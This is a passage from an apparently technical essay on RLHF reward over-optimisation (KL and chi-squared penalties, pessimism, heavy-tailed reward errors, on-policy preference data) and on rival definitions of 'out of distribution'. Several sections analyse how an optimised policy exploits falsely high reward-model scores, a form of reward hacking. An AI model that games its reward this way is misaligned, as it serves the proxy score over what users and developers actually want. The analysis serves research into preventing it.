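One precaution is to limit the scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that if every reward lies between 0 and $B$, the optimised policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most of order $B/\beta$. Capping the scores at 5 in the example would cut the region's share to about 0.015%. But small rewards can leave the reference policy's faults in place. In an example from the paper, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$, training on those values raises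 the neutral answer's share only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

### Pessimism about thinly covered answers

A reward model can fit its data as well as possible and still have almost no evidence for its highest score. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this problem when the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They prove that the error in the best-fitting weights shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ comparisons, in every direction that the comparisons cover. But they also construct a problem with four answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, for every $n$ above 1.

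A simpler case with three answers shows how more data can fail to help. Labelers compare A with B $n-1$ times and C with A once. C is worse than A by 1, so it wins that comparison with a probability of about 27%. If it wins, the best fit gives C the highest score the model permits, because no other comparison lowers it. The policy then picks C and loses 1. The average loss is therefore at least about 0.27, however many times labelers compare A with B.

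Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. Instead of using the best-fitting reward, the developer considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons and judges each policy by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. In the three-answer case, many comparisons determine how A and B differ, but one comparison leaves open that C is far worse than A, so the pessimistic policy doesn't choose C. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's loss is then at most a constant times

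$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\times\;(\text{how poorly the data cover the best policy})$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The data need to cover the best policy, but they need not cover the bad ones. If they cover the best policy poorly, the guarantee still applies to any other policy that they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

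The assumptions fit language models badly. The features are assumed to be fixed and known in advance, as if developers trained only the last layer of the reward model, but OpenAI trained the whole network for InstructGPT. The constant hidden in the bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. With 4,096 features, 33,000 comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, the bound on the typical error in a reward difference is about 53, even if the remaining unspecified constant is only 1. The largest possible error is 20, so the bound gives no information. Zhu and colleagues add that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and suggest that penalising departures from the reference policy can provide some of the same caution.

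### A stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty supplies too little of that caution. They replace it with a penalty that adds the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\right)^2\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(C^\pi-1)$$

where $\mu$ is now the reference policy, which also generated the answers in the data. The second equality explains the choice. $C^\pi$ is the quantity that limits how far errors can grow, so penalising chi-squared divergence penalises exactly the loss of coverage. Their algorithm is DPO with one change to the loss: the logarithm of the probability ratio becomes the ratio plus its logarithm.

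If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ideal policy under the KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to about $1+R/\beta$. In the one-in-a-million example, the region becomes about 18 times as likely instead of 998,000 times.

| Method, with false scores of 20 unless capped | Region's share of the policy |
|---|---|
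| KL penalty, β = 1 | 99.8% |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 2.2% |
| KL penalty, β = 1, scores capped at 5 | 0.015% |
| Best of 100 samples | 0.01% |
| KL and chi-squared penalty, β = 1 | 0.0018% |

Huang and colleagues use a small example to show that adding a chi-squared term to DPO can decide whether training helps. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time and a useless answer almost half the time. It also has two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each with probability $1/(2n)$. In about 14% of datasets with $n$ comparisons, neither rare answer appears, so there is no evidence about which one is good. If the fitted reward then favours the bad one, DPO with $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$ puts about 96% of the policy's probability on it. With the chi-squared term, the bad answer gets about 0.5%, and nearly all the rest goes to the safe answer. A larger $\beta$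 would keep DPO away from the bad answer but would also keep more of the useless ones, and Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of $\beta$ works for DPO.

Their main theorem says that with high probability the new algorithm's loss, compared with any policy $\pi^*$, is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

when the developer tunes $\beta$ for $\pi^*$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent, and $V$ limits the range of rewards that those policies imply. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the model can represent the ideal policy. It doesn't require linear rewards, which makes it more relevant to language models than the result of Zhu and colleagues. But a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has $\ln|\Pi|$ of up to 78 billion, far more than any number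 of human comparisons. A finer measure of complexity would give a smaller figure, although for large networks it may still be too large to be useful. The theorem is better read as a reason to prefer one penalty over another than as a promise about a particular chatbot.

The Bradley-Terry assumption also matters. Without it, preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Huang and colleagues prove that, for such general preferences, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the target policy.

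A chi-squared penalty also has a drawback, because it restrains rare excellent answers as much as rare overrated ones. Huang and colleagues accept this because data with few examples of an answer can't justify much confidence in it.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable". This claim and Huang and colleagues' theorem about avoiding over-optimisation are mostly about different errors. Lambert is concerned that the labelers' judgments are a proxy for what users want, so a policy can score better by those judgments while users become less satisfied. Huang and colleagues assume that the labelers' reward is the goal, and show that much of the damage from estimating it badly comes from the algorithm rather than from missing data.

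### Errors with heavy tails

In the one-in-a-million example the KL divergence at least gives a warning, since 13.8 nats is a large movement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a policy could exploit errors while hardly moving at all. They write the reward model's score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

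$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from error in the scores while true value is light-tailed, that policy's average true value stays close to the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

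Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to answers with errors above 1,000 gains about 15 in average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives one part in 100,000 to answers with errors above a million, it gains about the same, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as $e^{-x}$, giving 1% to answers with errors above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats.

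Switching from a policy that uses errors above 1,000 to one that uses errors above a million makes KL divergence nearly vanish but makes chi-squared divergence much larger. The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. If the average squared error is finite, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound limits what any policy can gain from errors at a given $C^\pi$. For still heavier tails, where the average squared error is infinite, the bound no longer gives a limit.

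Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value $V$ and error $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, then average true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The ideal policy weights answers by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\times e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, this weighting raises average true value as much as it would if there were no error. For example, if both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for true value and 0.5 for error, then optimising with $\beta=0.5$ raises average true value by 2 and average error by 0.5.

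Light tails alone aren't enough to ensure that selecting for higher scores raises true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only among answers of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours middling answers with huge errors, and the average true value returns to where it started.

The heavy-tail theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, because a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't be formally heavy-tailed. They could still behave as if they were over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and most of the distributions they sampled looked light-tailed, although scores for random text from Starling 7B-alpha, the larger model, were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences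 that Starling would score highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't exclude worse errors elsewhere.

Kwa and colleagues' assumption that error and quality are independent looks less plausible. Other researchers have measured over-optimisation in systems whose errors may well be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains this. An answer might get a falsely high score because it is long and flattering, and the same features might make it worse. They also stress that the policies in their theorem, which barely differ from the starting model, are only some of the policies that score well, and that ordinary training probably doesn't find them.

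### Collecting judgments as the policy moves

Penalties keep the policy near its existing data, but it is also possible to collect new data by comparing the policy's own answers. In the one-in-a-million example, a pair of answers from the reference policy contains one strange answer and one ordinary one about once in 500,000 comparisons. A pair from the optimised policy does so about once in 240, since most pairs contain two strange answers. If one answer comes from each policy, nearly every comparison is between a strange answer and an ordinary one, and so tests the false score. The reward model predicts that the strange answer almost always wins, but labelers would choose it about half the time, so a few dozen comparisons would expose the error.

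Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove how much such data can help DPO. In their algorithm the current policy generates a batch of pairs, labelers judge them, the developer updates the policy, and the new policy generates the next batch. If each batch is large enough, every update brings the policy closer to the target. The next batch then covers the target better, so the next update is more accurate. To bring the remaining error down to $\varepsilon$, the totals are roughly

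$$\text{fresh pairs each round: } C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad\text{pairs from the starting policy only: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ measures how poorly policies up to a given distance from the target cover it. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the factors multiplying $C$ are about 4.6 and 10,000. The figure for old data is a worst-case lower bound, so on some problems no method that uses only the starting policy's answers can beat it.

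Even with fresh data, poor initial coverage increases the amount of data needed, because each batch must exceed a threshold of about $C$, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. The proof also assumes Bradley-Terry choices, a policy determined by a weighted sum of known features, and labelers whose choices follow the true preference probabilities exactly. Kim and colleagues offer a second method that chooses informative comparisons in advance. It needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on $C$, but it assumes the same simplified setting.

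Generating new answers during training can help even without new preference judgments. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem by Song and co-authors that offline methods such as DPO need data covering all the policies they might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The survey attributes the difference to online methods' ability to explore, which seems incomplete because a fixed reward model isn't updated on the new answers it scores. Song and co-authors' hybrid method suggests a more limited benefit. It learns preferences from existing pairs and uses new answers only to compute the KL penalty, so the penalty restrains the answers the policy actually gives. Another survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), reports that this hybrid outperforms purely offline methods.

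Good coverage can also make pessimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a method that uses its fitted preferences without adjustment needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, if the dataset has a suitable coverage coefficient. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues, because the failures they describe occur when an answer that looks good has little coverage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) similarly reports that offline learning can compete with any policy the data cover well.

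These coverage theorems usually keep the distribution of prompts fixed, so they are about new answers to familiar questions. A method that protects against new users or subjects has to consider changes in the data distribution itself. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train against the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Under linear rewards and a coverage condition, they prove that the squared error in the policy's parameters shrinks like $d/n$. If the distance is KL or chi-squared divergence, the worst distribution can only reweight examples already in the data. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move, also allows new examples, but only within the distance the developer has chosen.

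### From worst cases to typical training

The upper bounds don't rule out failure, but they don't predict it either. The lower bounds, like the no-free-lunch theorem, show that there are problems on which these methods do badly, but not how often developers meet them. In Huang and colleagues' example, two rewards fit the data equally well, and DPO fails because the fit picks the wrong one. They assume that an adversary breaks the tie, but in a real network inductive bias would break it, possibly in favour of the right reward.

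The formula for the ideal policy also assumes that optimisation finds every high-scoring answer, but real training learns from the answers it samples. A run that drew 100,000 answers from the reference policy would have about a 10% chance of sampling any from a one-in-a-million region. If it sampled none, the false score of 20 would have no direct effect. Training might still reach the region in small steps if slightly strange answers scored slightly too well, though early stopping could end the run first.

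The worst case is more likely when there are very many kinds of rare answer, because the reward model will almost certainly overestimate at least one of them seriously. With 1,000 one-in-a-million regions, each with a 1% chance of a false score of 20, we should expect about 10 such errors, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. How quickly training finds these errors depends on where they lie relative to the answers the policy tries, and none of these theorems describes that for a large network.

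The theorems also concern average reward, not stability across retraining. The 99.8% calculation is the same whether each retrained reward model puts the false score in the same region or a different one.

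## What "out of distribution" can mean

The coverage bounds divide by $\mu(y)$, the probability of an answer in the training distribution, which a developer can't look up. The developer has only past prompts and answers, which a new input may or may not resemble. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls the task of detecting OOD inputs "notoriously ill-defined", even though it studies image classifiers, whose training data is at least a fixed collection of labelled photographs.

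Researchers have proposed several exact meanings for "out of distribution," so loose usage alone wouldn't show that the term has no operational definition. That claim is right only if every proposed meaning fails when applied to a single input, given a learning algorithm and its training data.

### Difference in distribution

A new dataset is usually called out of distribution if its inputs come from a different probability distribution than the training inputs, as in *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023). This definition is exact, but it applies to datasets rather than individual inputs, and the same input can come from many sources. Someone might type the egg question into a cooking website, a food-safety quiz or OpenAI's trial interface.

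Suppose 1% of the training prompts are about cooking, but at a company that adopts the chatbot, 2% are. A cooking question is twice as probable at the company as in training, which is very weak evidence about where any one question came from. Detecting the change reliably (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change) would take about 800 prompts. Formally, though, all of the company's traffic is out of distribution, including any prompt that also appears word for word in the training set. The same would be true if the share of cooking questions had risen from 1% to 1.001%, a change that would hardly affect any model.

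In practice people compare summaries of the data, and whether they judge an input to be out of distribution can depend on which summaries they choose. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 examples from each of two sources with two features. Each feature had the same distribution in both sources, but the features were independent in one and slightly correlated in the other. Tests on each feature separately found no difference. The quantity to predict was the product of the two features, so the correlation affected how the trained model used them. When they compared how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions, they found a clear difference, with p-values below $10^{-147}$.

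A finite training sample also doesn't identify the distribution it came from. A million examples could have come from a distribution in which the rare drug question has a probability of 1 in 100 million, or from one in which it never occurs. They could even have come from a distribution that gives each of those million examples equal probability and everything else zero probability. This last distribution makes the observed data more probable than any realistic one does, and if it were the true source, every input absent from the training set would be out of distribution.

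*What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) criticises a standard definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. It warns that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. It distinguishes four meaningful types of shifted data, which it calls transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For a chatbot trained on everyday questions, a transformed distribution might be the same questions with spelling mistakes, and a related one might be everyday questions from users in another country. A complement distribution might be questions on subjects that the training set leaves out, and a synthetic one might be prompts written by a program.

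The distinction is useful because a method that handles spelling mistakes may do nothing for new subjects. But these are types of distribution, and a single input can fit several. A misspelled question on a new subject from a foreign user could belong to at least three, and we can't tell which from its text alone.

### A winning run in a videogame

Even complete knowledge of the source may not settle the matter. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave an example in a comment on Zack M. Davis's post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), which discusses images that neural networks misclassify even though they look ordinary to people.

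Let $D$ be the distribution of runs of a videogame, each recorded as a sequence of play together with the reward it earned. Byrnes splits $D$ into $D_1$, the runs with a reward above 7, and $D_2$, the rest. He supposes that only one run in a googol ($10^{100}$) belongs to $D_1$. This is plausible, because a player who presses buttons at random for 20 minutes can easily have an even smaller chance of beating the first mini-boss. A developer samples a million runs to learn $D$. The chance that any of them comes from $D_1$ is about $10^{-94}$, so in practice they all come from $D_2$. If a new run then earns a reward of 30, which puts it in $D_1$, is it out of distribution?

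Byrnes thinks that both answers are arguable. The developer set out to learn $D$, which contains the run, so the run could count as in distribution. But every run used in training came from $D_2$, which doesn't contain it, so it could also count as out of distribution. A run that beats the mini-boss also reaches a stage of the game that no training run reached, and most people would call that stage unfamiliar.

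The example came up in an argument about whether a developer could get good play by learning $D$ and then sampling only runs with high rewards. Byrnes thought this would work in theory, if someone could learn all of $D$, but would fail in practice because random sampling never shows the part that matters. Another commenter had said that it may work in practice but that theory doesn't support it. Runs that make up an exponentially small part of $D$ have an exponentially small effect on the training loss, so a low loss is almost no evidence about them. As the commenter then suggested, the disagreement was largely about whether "theory" includes the assumption that the developer has already learned $D$.

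As with the winning run, the reference policy can produce the overrated answers in the one-in-a-million example, but the preference data would probably include none of them.

A natural compromise is to call an input in distribution if the training sample probably includes something like it. Whether an input qualifies then depends on the sample's size as well as its source. With $10^{101}$ runs, the developer would expect about ten from $D_1$, so winning runs would count as in distribution even though $D$ had not changed. We must also decide what counts as "like it". Every training example is like the winning run if it only has to last 20 minutes, but none is if it has to be identical.

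### Low density

Defining "out of distribution" by probability density seems to avoid the need to choose a group. The developer fits a model of the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs and calls a new input out of distribution if its density falls below some threshold. The developer can classify a single input this way without knowing the correct answer for it.

The verdict depends on how someone chose to write the input down. Let $X$ be a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is more unusual than any other. Now record $Y = X^2$ instead, which carries exactly the same information. The probability that $Y$ is at most $y$ equals the probability that $X$ is at most $\sqrt{y}$, which is $\sqrt{y}$, and differentiating gives the density:

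$$p_Y(y)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}},\qquad p_Y(0.01)=5,\qquad p_Y(1)=0.5$$

With a threshold of 0.6, someone who records $X$ would reject no events as out of distribution. Someone who records $X^2$ would reject every event in which $X$ exceeds about 0.83, or one event in six. Someone who records $(1-X)^2$ would also reject one event in six, but these would be the events in which $X$ is below about 0.17.

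Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, use this dependence to argue that better density models won't make the approach reliable. A picture has the same correct label whether it is stored as pixels, as a JPEG file or in encrypted form. A perfect classifier for pixels also works perfectly on the other formats if a program first converts the file back to pixels. A density threshold doesn't carry over in this way, because the conversion changes the densities. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example from searches for rare signals among ordinary background events. A suitable change of variables leaves the background with no low-density region to search, so a density-based search misses the signal.

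Fixing the coordinates once and for all would remove this arbitrariness, but low density would still be a poor definition. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, suppose that the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a model has learned this density perfectly. The shifted data also have mean 0, but a much smaller standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The model's average log density is

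$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi-\tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{ on training data,}\qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi-\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\ \text{ on shifted data.}$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to about −1.42 and −0.92. The shifted data score higher because they lie near the peak of the training density. Zhang and Wischik use the example to explain a finding by Nalisnick and co-authors that had seemed paradoxical. A density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher scores to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs from CIFAR-10. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values and vary less, so they lie inside the training data much as the narrow normal distribution lies inside the wide one.

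Zhang and Wischik argue that a region can have high density and still contain no samples, so the house numbers may have high density even though nothing like them was in the training set. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all draws from a standard normal distribution lie between 98 and 102 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about $e^{5000}$ times as high as at a distance of 100, but the region around the centre is so small that in practice no sample will fall there.

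### Probable strings that look wrong

The objection about coordinates is weaker for language models. A text is a string of symbols from a finite list, so it has a probability rather than a density, and converting every text to another file format without loss doesn't change that probability. However, a string with high probability can still be unusual.

*The highest probability outcome can be out of distribution*, a LessWrong post, describes an imaginary gaming house where everyone is expected to cheat, with dice that land on six 58% of the time. A player who rolls nothing but sixes would still arouse suspicion, even though that is the most probable sequence. For 100 rolls, the probability of all sixes is about $2\times10^{-24}$, while a particular sequence with exactly 58 sixes has a probability of about $10^{-59}$. But there are more than $10^{57}$ such sequences, and together they have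 a probability of about 8%.

One repair is to reject any sequence whose probability is unusually high or unusually low. This catches the run of sixes but not 58 sixes followed by 42 ones. Nobody in the gaming house would accept that sequence, but it has exactly the same probability as an ordinary-looking one with 58 sixes. To reject it, we would have to decide that order matters and check the order of the rolls as well as their probability.

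A commenter under the post proposed a better account of the suspicion. People call a sequence out of distribution when it is unlikely enough that some other explanation becomes more probable. If one player in 1,000 uses dice that always land on six, then 13 sixes in a row are enough to make such dice the more likely explanation. Zhang and Wischik reach the same idea from statistics. If the alternative source is known, the best test of whether an input came from it is the likelihood ratio

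$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test detects more of the alternative's inputs at the same false alarm rate than a threshold on the ratio of the two densities. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

Using this ratio requires specifying $p_{\text{out}}$. We know what cheats do in the gaming house, but a developer who worries about unfamiliar questions doesn't know their distribution. The post's author replied to the commenter that if the learner had data on every alternative, everything would be in distribution. Zhang and Wischik show that several existing methods amount to using a stand-in for $p_{\text{out}}$. If the stand-in is a constant, the ratio reduces to low density. Other methods use a large collection of miscellaneous images,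 or a distribution that favours images which compress well. Each choice gives "out of distribution" a different meaning. For example, a photograph of a blank wall, which compresses very well, might be out of distribution by the compression method but in distribution by low density.

### Support and the convex hull

An input can be called out of distribution if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. This definition doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates and needs no threshold. It would count the winning run as in distribution, even though the run's probability is one in a googol.

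Almost no text is out of distribution under this definition, which requires a probability of zero. A language model gives every string some probability, so every possible answer is in the support of the reference policy. Any string that fits in the text box also has some chance of arriving from a user, if only through accidental keypresses. Even if a prompt did have zero probability, a finite sample couldn't establish it. If a type of prompt never appears among 33,000 independent examples, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 1 in 11,000, and a busy service might receive prompts that common many times a minute.

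The convex hull replaces the unknown support with a region that can be computed from the data. It is the smallest region that contains all the training examples and the straight line between any two points in the region. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Inputs inside the hull count as interpolation, and those outside it count as extrapolation.

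In two dimensions this matches intuition fairly well, but with many features nearly every ordinary input falls outside. Suppose each example has 100 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution, and the training set has a million examples. A new example from the same distribution will lie about $\sqrt{100}=10$ units from the centre. The training examples' projections onto the line from the centre through the new example also follow a standard normal distribution. For a new example exactly 10 units out, the chance that a given training example reaches as far along this line is about $10^{-23}$, and the chance that any of the million does is below $10^{-17}$. If none does, the new example lies beyond all of them along the line and is therefore outside the hull.

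Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued more generally in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the hull of the training data. Image classifiers do well on new photographs from familiar sources, so being outside the hull can't by itself mean that a model will fail. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee that it will succeed either. The pixel-by-pixel average of a photograph of a bird and a photograph of a lorry lies inside the hull of any training set that contains both, although it shows neither a bird nor a lorry.

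### Distance from the training examples

By an unfamiliar input, most people perhaps mean one that is far from the nearest training examples. This makes unfamiliarity a matter of degree, which seems right, since someone could turn the egg question into a question about tax law one word at a time without passing an obvious boundary. But measuring distance requires a list of features and a scale for each.

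How far a prompt seems from the training data depends on the scale used for each of its features, and the data don't determine which scale is right. Suppose a developer describes prompts by their length in words and the share of those words that are Welsh. A training prompt has 20 words, none of them Welsh. A new prompt of 20 Welsh words is 1 unit away from it, and a new English prompt of 60 words is 40 units away, so the English prompt seems much stranger. If the developer measures length in hundreds of words instead, the English prompt is only 0.4 units away and the Welsh prompt seems stranger.

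A neural network computes its own features, which are a less arbitrary choice. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) uses them in a procedure that tests inputs to an image classifier one at a time. Each layer of the network turns the image into a new list of numbers. At every layer, the procedure finds the labelled validation examples whose lists are closest to the new image's, and tests whether one class is significantly nearer than the others. If no class has enough support across the layers, or if the image lies too far from the convex hull of the predicted class, the procedure does not classify it.

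Taken literally, the claim that no procedure exists is therefore false. A developer can run p-DkNN on a trained network without knowing the correct label. Whether p-DkNN is reliable is a separate question, as is whether a program can learn to make such decisions at all, which *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) investigates. A better version of the claim is that the meaning of "out of distribution" doesn't determine which procedure to use. Dziedzic and colleagues had to choose the number of neighbours, the significance level and the permitted distance from the hull, and different choices would change how some images are classified. Two developers with the same network and data could choose differently without either misunderstanding the term.

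The network's own features can also discard what makes an input unfamiliar. A reward model that learned only to count facts and errors might not represent the language of an answer, so a Welsh answer could have the same features as an English one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that feature-based methods conflate being far away in feature space with being out of distribution, and that uncertainty-based methods make a similar mistake with uncertainty. A classifier may be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous photograph and confident about a kind of object absent from its training data.

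### Definitions relative to the learner

Under all of these definitions, an input can count as unfamiliar even when the difference has no effect on the model. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a linear model with three features, where the quantity to predict depends only on the first two. If the mean of the third feature later changes, the new data are out of distribution in the ordinary sense, but a model that gives that feature no weight behaves exactly as before. They therefore also define OOD relative to a model, by whether its predictions, or the features' contributions to those predictions, have a different distribution on the new data. Both definitions still apply to whole datasets.

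Many researchers would say that the shifts worth detecting are changes in meaning. Ahmed and Courville argue this in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, with meaning judged within a specified context such as object recognition. For an image classifier, such a shift is often an object from a class that was absent from training. A reward model has no obvious equivalent, because its label only records which of two answers was preferred, so there are no new classes to detect. Someone would first have to decide whether a new subject, language or kind of user counts as a relevant change.

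Yang and colleagues contrast this search for new classes with the more recent aim of detecting inputs on which the model fails. Under that aim, an input is out of distribution for a model if the model gets it wrong. This definition has the advantage of being relative to the learner, as the claim requires. A linear model and a large network trained on the same data can therefore have different out-of-distribution inputs.

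This definition has two serious drawbacks. A developer has to know the correct answer before applying it, and by then usually no longer needs it. The definition also classifies inputs as unfamiliar when the model has only made an ordinary mistake on them. It would be odd to say that every familiar comparison on which InstructGPT's reward model disagreed with labelers was out of distribution.

Errors on familiar inputs can also be too rare for any test to find. Davis describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and co-authors in which a network classified points as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes were too short or too long to separate the spheres, so some points on the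 spheres were on the wrong side. These misclassified points are adversarial examples that belong to the training distribution, although Dziedzic and colleagues describe adversarial examples, inputs that someone has designed to cause errors, as "a form of worst-case out-of-distribution inputs".

Two other definitions depend on the learning algorithm and don't require knowing the correct answer. In one, the developer trains the model ten times from different random starting points and calls an input out of distribution if the ten models disagree about it. This is a good procedure, but under this definition, behaviour on OOD inputs varies between training runs by definition, so it can't be used to test that claim.

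Under the other definition, an input is in distribution if every rule that the learner could represent and that fits the training data gives the same output for it. For a linear model, a program can check this with elementary algebra. A large network can fit the same data in so many ways that some of those rules will give different outputs for almost any new input. Because the definition ignores inductive bias, nearly everything would be out of distribution, including new questions of exactly the kind the network was trained on.

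The linear reward model described earlier, which adds 2 points for each correct fact and subtracts 1 for each error, lets us compare these definitions exactly. Suppose no training answer had more than three correct facts or three errors, none was in Welsh, and the true reward is linear.

| Meaning of "out of distribution" | English answer with 500 facts and 40 errors | Welsh answer with 2 facts and 1 error |
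|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull | Out | Out |
| Far from every training answer | About 500 units away | 1 unit away |
| Fitting rules disagree | In | Out |
| Retrained models disagree (random starting weights) | In | Out |
| Retrained models disagree (starting weights of zero) | In | In |
| The model is wrong | In | Unknown until someone judges Welsh answers |

Distance gives the most misleading result here. The English answer is about 500 times as far from the training data as the Welsh one, but it is the one the model is certain to score correctly.

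### Several training distributions at once

Anyone who calls an input out of distribution for a language model also has to specify which distribution they mean, because developers train the model on several kinds of data. They start with a vast collection of text (pretraining) and later use preference data and prompts for reinforcement learning. A Welsh question about eggs may well resemble something in the pretraining text, since the web contains plenty of Welsh, but it would be unusual in preference data as heavily English as InstructGPT's. If the last stage of training used only mathematics and programming problems, even the English question about eggs would be unlike anything in that stage's data.

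Pooling all the data would give a single answer, but it would hide the difference between pretraining text and preference data. Pretraining text could teach a model what Welsh speakers write about eggs, while preference data records which answers labelers choose. A model could therefore understand the question without any evidence of how labelers would judge a Welsh answer. Whether that gap is harmful depends on how far preferences learned in English carry over to Welsh, and specifying which distribution is meant doesn't settle that.

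Reinforcement learning adds a series of distributions, because the policy's answers change as it trains. During use, a model's input can also include its own earlier output. When a chatbot works on a task for hours, it may have written much of the text it receives as input.

Developers of leading models often don't disclose these datasets, so an outside researcher may have nothing to compare an input with. The LessWrong post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* asks how someone with only a model's weights could tell which inputs it "expects". One option is to look at the probabilities the model gives to text, which after pretraining estimate how common a text is in the training data. After feedback training, a researcher can't tell from an answer's probability whether it is likely because it was common in the text or because it scored well.

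Full disclosure of the training text would be of limited help in deciding whether a user's message is out of distribution. A program could search the text for an exact copy of the message, but most messages longer than a few words are new. To find near matches, the program would need a measure of similarity, which requires the same choices of features and scale as a measure of distance.

### Shifts that experimenters name

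Experimenters can reply that they don't need a general definition, because they state where their training and test data came from and publish both. For example, a developer might train a reward model on English comparisons and test it on 2,000 Welsh ones. Li and colleagues list similar everyday cases, such as images from different hospitals, roads in different cities and speech in different accents. Anyone with the two datasets can repeat the test without setting a density threshold or choosing a feature space.

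This reply seems to me right about experiments, and it rescues a good deal.

Researchers can use 2,000 Welsh comparisons to test whether two training runs rank the same Welsh answers differently, or whether small changes in wording reverse a ranking. They can then test the claim that feedback-trained systems must be unstable on unfamiliar inputs separately for each distribution shift.

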